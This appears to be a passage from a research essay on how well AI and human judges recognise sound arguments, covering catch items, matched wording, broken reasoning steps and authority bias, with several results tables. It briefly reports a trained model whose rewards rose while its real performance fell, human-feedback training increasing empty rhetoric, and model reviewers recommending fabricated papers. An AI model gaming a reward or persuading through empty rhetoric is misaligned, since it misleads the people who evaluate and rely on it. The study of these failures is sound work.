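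*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke experts' reasons for preferring an answer into separate points and counted how many of them a model judge also gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right answer but cited its "Under 100 Characters" label and its emoji. The larger o3 chose the same answer because the other one broke the limit. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but o3-mini's score for matching the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower.

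The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because each could list only five reasons and may have given good ones that the experts didn't mention.

A correct reason also has to affect the verdict. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that model reviewers often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers and then recommended accepting them.

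Nobody appears to have required human debate judges to restate the decisive point before their verdicts counted. The closest check is the related question that Carro and colleagues asked after some debates, which has the advantage that judges don't need to explain anything in their own words.

Asking about consequences has the same advantage. For example, a judge could be asked whether the trial would show that the drug helps if only 100 of the untreated patients had recovered. A judge who followed the plain argument should say yes, because the recovery rate would be 70% with the drug and 50% without it.

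*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a large difference between asking model judges about reasons and asking them about consequences. The judges read explanations of why someone's request had failed. If a request failed for two reasons and the explanation gave only one, the explanation could be true but useless as advice. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished advice that would work from advice that wouldn't, and were hardly better at tracking whether the explanation was faithful to the decision.

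The researchers also asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation that would work above one that wouldn't about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 92% for Gemma-4-31B but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B, so a better question doesn't make every judge reliable.

### Mixing in impressive but empty arguments

A third argument about the drug could be added that is meaningless, like some items in the DIT, such as "Efficacy is the horizon towards which every dosage converges." A judge who prefers this to the plain argument is almost certainly responding to how it sounds. Rejecting it is much weaker evidence of understanding, because a judge could recognize nonsense and still miss the mistake in the elaborate argument, which contains real figures.

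No study appears to have put lofty nonsense into AI debates to test judges. The nearest equivalent is BullshitBench, which gives models nonsensical prompts and records whether they object. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. This skill is useful for a judge, but the benchmark doesn't make a model choose between nonsense and a plain argument.

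*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of catch item, in which the two answers were identical and the correct verdict was a tie. Two open models declared a tie on all 102 items, under both neutral and strict instructions. The researchers then paired the same answers with worse ones of similar length. One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, chose the better answer only 59% of the time under the strict instructions, compared with 82% under the neutral ones. Ties counted as misses, so a judge that is reluctant to choose can get every catch item right and still often fail to pick the better answer.

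### Matching length and wording

Another control that tests the surface account is to rewrite both arguments about the drug in the same style and at the same length. If a judge that preferred the elaborate argument switches to the sound one once the wording matches, it can recognize the better argument but was misled by the original wording. If it has no preference between the matched versions, it probably relied only on the wording.

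Matching two answers on length alone is not enough, because other attributes predict a judge's preference better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well single attributes of two answers predict which one a model judge will prefer. The more assertive answer won about 65% of the time, the more technical one 64%, and the more verbose one 59%. Some of the other attributes, such as depth and specificity, are often merits, so a researcher who matched the answers on those too might remove the difference the judge was supposed to find.

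Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, avoided much of this problem by starting from correct answers. A model expanded each answer into a short explanation and wrote a matching one with a single planted error. The researchers then made two more versions of each pair, one polished and one with the flawed explanation padded to roughly twice its length.

Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures over the full set. The table covers 245 harder items, each of which at least one judge got wrong. For the last two columns, a judge had to be right on both the plain and altered versions.

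| Judge | Caught a made-up fact | Caught a missing qualification | Right with and without polish | Right with and without padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 59% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 67% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 63% | 16% | 11% |

Llama handled polished writing adequately but often chose the wrong answer when that answer was longer. A single score for "style bias" would have hidden this difference. The low figures make the weaker judges look worse than they are, because the items were selected partly on the basis of those judges' mistakes. All of these models are also fairly old now.

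### Breaking one step of a good argument

A researcher can also damage the sound argument and leave its style and conclusion alone:

> No. Only half of the people who stopped taking the drug recovered, so the drug does nothing.

The answer is still "no", but the reason is bad because people who stopped may have been sicker to begin with. A judge who goes by how an argument sounds or what it concludes should like this version about as much as the original, while one who recognizes or understands good reasoning should like it less. The researcher also needs a harmless edit for comparison, since some judges react to any change.

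Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested a dozen automatic reviewers on altered versions of 133 published AI papers. Some alterations introduced flaws, such as turning a correlation into a causal claim, and others were harmless, such as switching between American and British spelling. None of the reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits in their scores, tone or attention to soundness. The same measurements clearly distinguished a simulated reviewer that did report the flaws, so they could have detected a difference.

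However, the reviewers were writing general reviews, and nobody had asked them to look for a broken inference. Some of the flaws were also small, such as one that changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. The systems used models of the GPT-4.1 generation, and newer models may well do better.

The judges tested by Li and colleagues had an easier job because they saw the sound and flawed versions side by side. Their results suggest that the type of error matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 92% of the made-up facts but only 59% of the missing qualifications. On another set of hard items, built without using the judges' mistakes, the seven judges caught between 33% and 57% of the missing qualifications, where guessing would catch half. That set had only 30 such items, but the weakness is worrying because persuasive arguments often mislead by leaving something out. The elaborate argument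 about the drug, for example, states no false figure but doesn't mention the patients who stopped.

Such a test should also include sound but unusual arguments, or a judge could pass by being suspicious of everything. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the best small judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers, but that these judges also sometimes rejected correct mathematics because the derivation was unfamiliar.

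### Using the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion

If only 100 of the untreated patients had recovered, counting everyone would show that the drug helps. The same reasoning would then lead to the opposite conclusion. A judge who follows the reasoning will accept it both times, while a judge who distrusts new drugs will accept it only when the answer is "no". This control mainly tests whether judges favor arguments because they agree with the conclusions, which was the political explanation for the moral preferences.

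Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, ran a very similar test using internet standards, which newer documents often replace. An answer that cites a replaced standard is wrong unless the question asks about a date when that standard was still in force. In a pilot, one open model objected to nearly every old citation regardless of the date in the question, so it would have scored very well on a test that contained only errors. The four judges in the main study, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted nearly all of the correct old citations.

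Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge said the standard had been replaced. They then gave the judges an official-looking record that wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone, out of 24 | Errors caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
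| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could evidently work out most of the answers, but often didn't once an authority seemed to have settled the question. So a judge who passes every check on anonymous arguments may still fail when one side cites an impressive source.

Logic puzzles offer another version of this control. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier findings that models, like people, tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. A 2026 competition, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), therefore scored systems both on whether they judged validity correctly and on how much believability influenced them.

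Nobody seems to have tested AI judges with moral arguments that are at the same stage but support opposite choices. The statements that Boom and colleagues used for and against Heinz's theft would be a good place to start.

### The pattern each account predicts

The table shows how four kinds of judge should respond to the drug trial. The last column is for someone who distrusts new drugs and accepts any argument that agrees with that view.

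| Task | Recognition | Surface | Comprehension beyond paraphrase | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sound "no" or elaborate unsound "yes" | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
| The same two arguments in matched wording | Sound | No clear preference | Sound | Sound |
| Plain sound "no" or lofty nonsense | Sound | Nonsense | Sound | Sound |
| Plain sound "no" or the version with a broken step | Sound | No clear preference | Sound | No clear preference |
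| New figures: plain sound "yes" or elaborate unsound "no" | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Unsound |
| Explain the choice | Cannot | Cannot, or praises the style | Explains badly | Defends the conclusion |
| Say unaided what the new figures would show | Guesses | Guesses | Correct | "The drug doesn't help" |

Three of the four judges get the first comparison right, so it is little help on its own in telling which judges understand. Only the last row clearly distinguishes comprehension from recognition, because there the judge has to use the idea without seeing an argument that contains it.

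A judge who chooses by elimination would be harder to spot. A judge who sees only that the elaborate argument is wrong will pick the plain one over it, whether the plain one is sound or broken. The test therefore has to pair the broken plain argument with the sound one.

### Whether judges should have to explain themselves

The main objection to a restatement test is that it rejects people who judge well but explain badly. Rest and his colleagues would expect many such people, since they think people have little access to their own reasoning. But without the test, we would accept judges who respond only to how an argument sounds.

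How much it matters to check understanding depends on the mix of raters. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 30 understand the arguments and can explain them, 15 recognize the better one but can't explain why, and 55 choose whichever sounds better. When the better answer also sounds better, all 100 choose it. When the worse answer sounds better, only 45 choose correctly, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to prefer the worse answer. A restatement test keeps only the 30 who can explain the arguments, and they choose correctly in both cases. It also excludes 15 good raters, but that loss is acceptable because the test removes the 55 who judge by sound.

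If 5 judges can explain why the better argument is better, 50 can recognize it but not explain why, and 45 go by how the arguments sound, the majority would be right without a test. Requiring an explanation would exclude 50 good judges and keep only 5.

There is some evidence that it is worth asking model judges for their reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When RRM-32B was right, its reasons were wrong 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same small model. Both copies' rewards rose steadily, but the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse at its tasks, while the other improved.

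Two judges can differ in many ways besides their reasons, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much. But Lai and colleagues also trained judges, rewarding one version for correct verdicts and another only when its verdict and reasons were both correct. On one benchmark, the larger of the judges trained on verdicts alone gave wrong reasons for 47% of its correct verdicts, compared with 29% for the judge that also needed good reasons. The second judge was also slightly more accurate, at 76.3% against 75.5%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a similar reward.

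Both studies used models to check the reasons, which has its own problems. In the study by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, did the checking and then got the best score of any judge. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict.

The objection is stronger for people, who can't be retrained so easily to explain themselves. Explaining also takes time, and the graduate-level researchers in the study by Feng and colleagues already needed 10.4 minutes on average to compare two difficult answers. A restatement test also favors fluent people, who may be good at finding respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds.

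A reasonable compromise is to accept unexplained verdicts from judges who reliably prefer sound arguments in matched wording, notice broken steps and change their minds when the figures change. This requires practice questions that have known answers and closely resemble the real questions. One judge that Usami and colleagues tested passed overall on 485 items under strict instructions, but chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer had followed precise instructions.

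### Where the comparison with moral development is weak

The people who wrote the moral statements were trying to represent a stage, and some tried to keep the wording plain. Nobody rewrote the statements thousands of times to see which version won the most approval, but training on human feedback does something close to that. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that this training increased every kind of misleading or empty language the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric. The moral studies therefore probably underestimate how strongly wording can influence someone who judges AI systems.

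The gap between reader and argument was also small. A stage 3 teenager reading a stage 5 argument is two stages behind, and the argument is only a sentence or two long and could be explained by some adults. An advanced AI system might give an argument with hundreds of steps that no person could follow. The sorting study suggests that people's judgment becomes unreliable not far above their own level, but it doesn't show whether an opponent's criticism would help across a much larger gap.

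Judging AI systems is easier in one respect, because many of the questions have answers that someone can check by running the code or counting the patients. Researchers can then measure how often a judge is right, whereas the moral studies could measure only how closely people agreed with Kohlberg. This advantage doesn't apply to moral advice or to research that nobody has carried out yet, which are the cases most like the moral studies.

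Even researchers who built on Kohlberg's work dispute his order of stages. Rest and colleagues still thought that moral reasoning develops and that later forms are better, but they gave up the idea that people move up one stage at a time and stopped defining the most advanced reasoning by one philosopher's theory. They also thought that Kohlberg's ideas applied better to laws and institutions than to personal relationships, where people value loyalty and special care more than impartiality. A rater who prefers an answer about standing by a friend to one about impartial rules may understand both answers and disagree with Kohlberg's order. Checking whether a judge notices a faulty inference about a drug trial is a much safer test, because the inference is a mistake whatever one thinks of Kohlberg.
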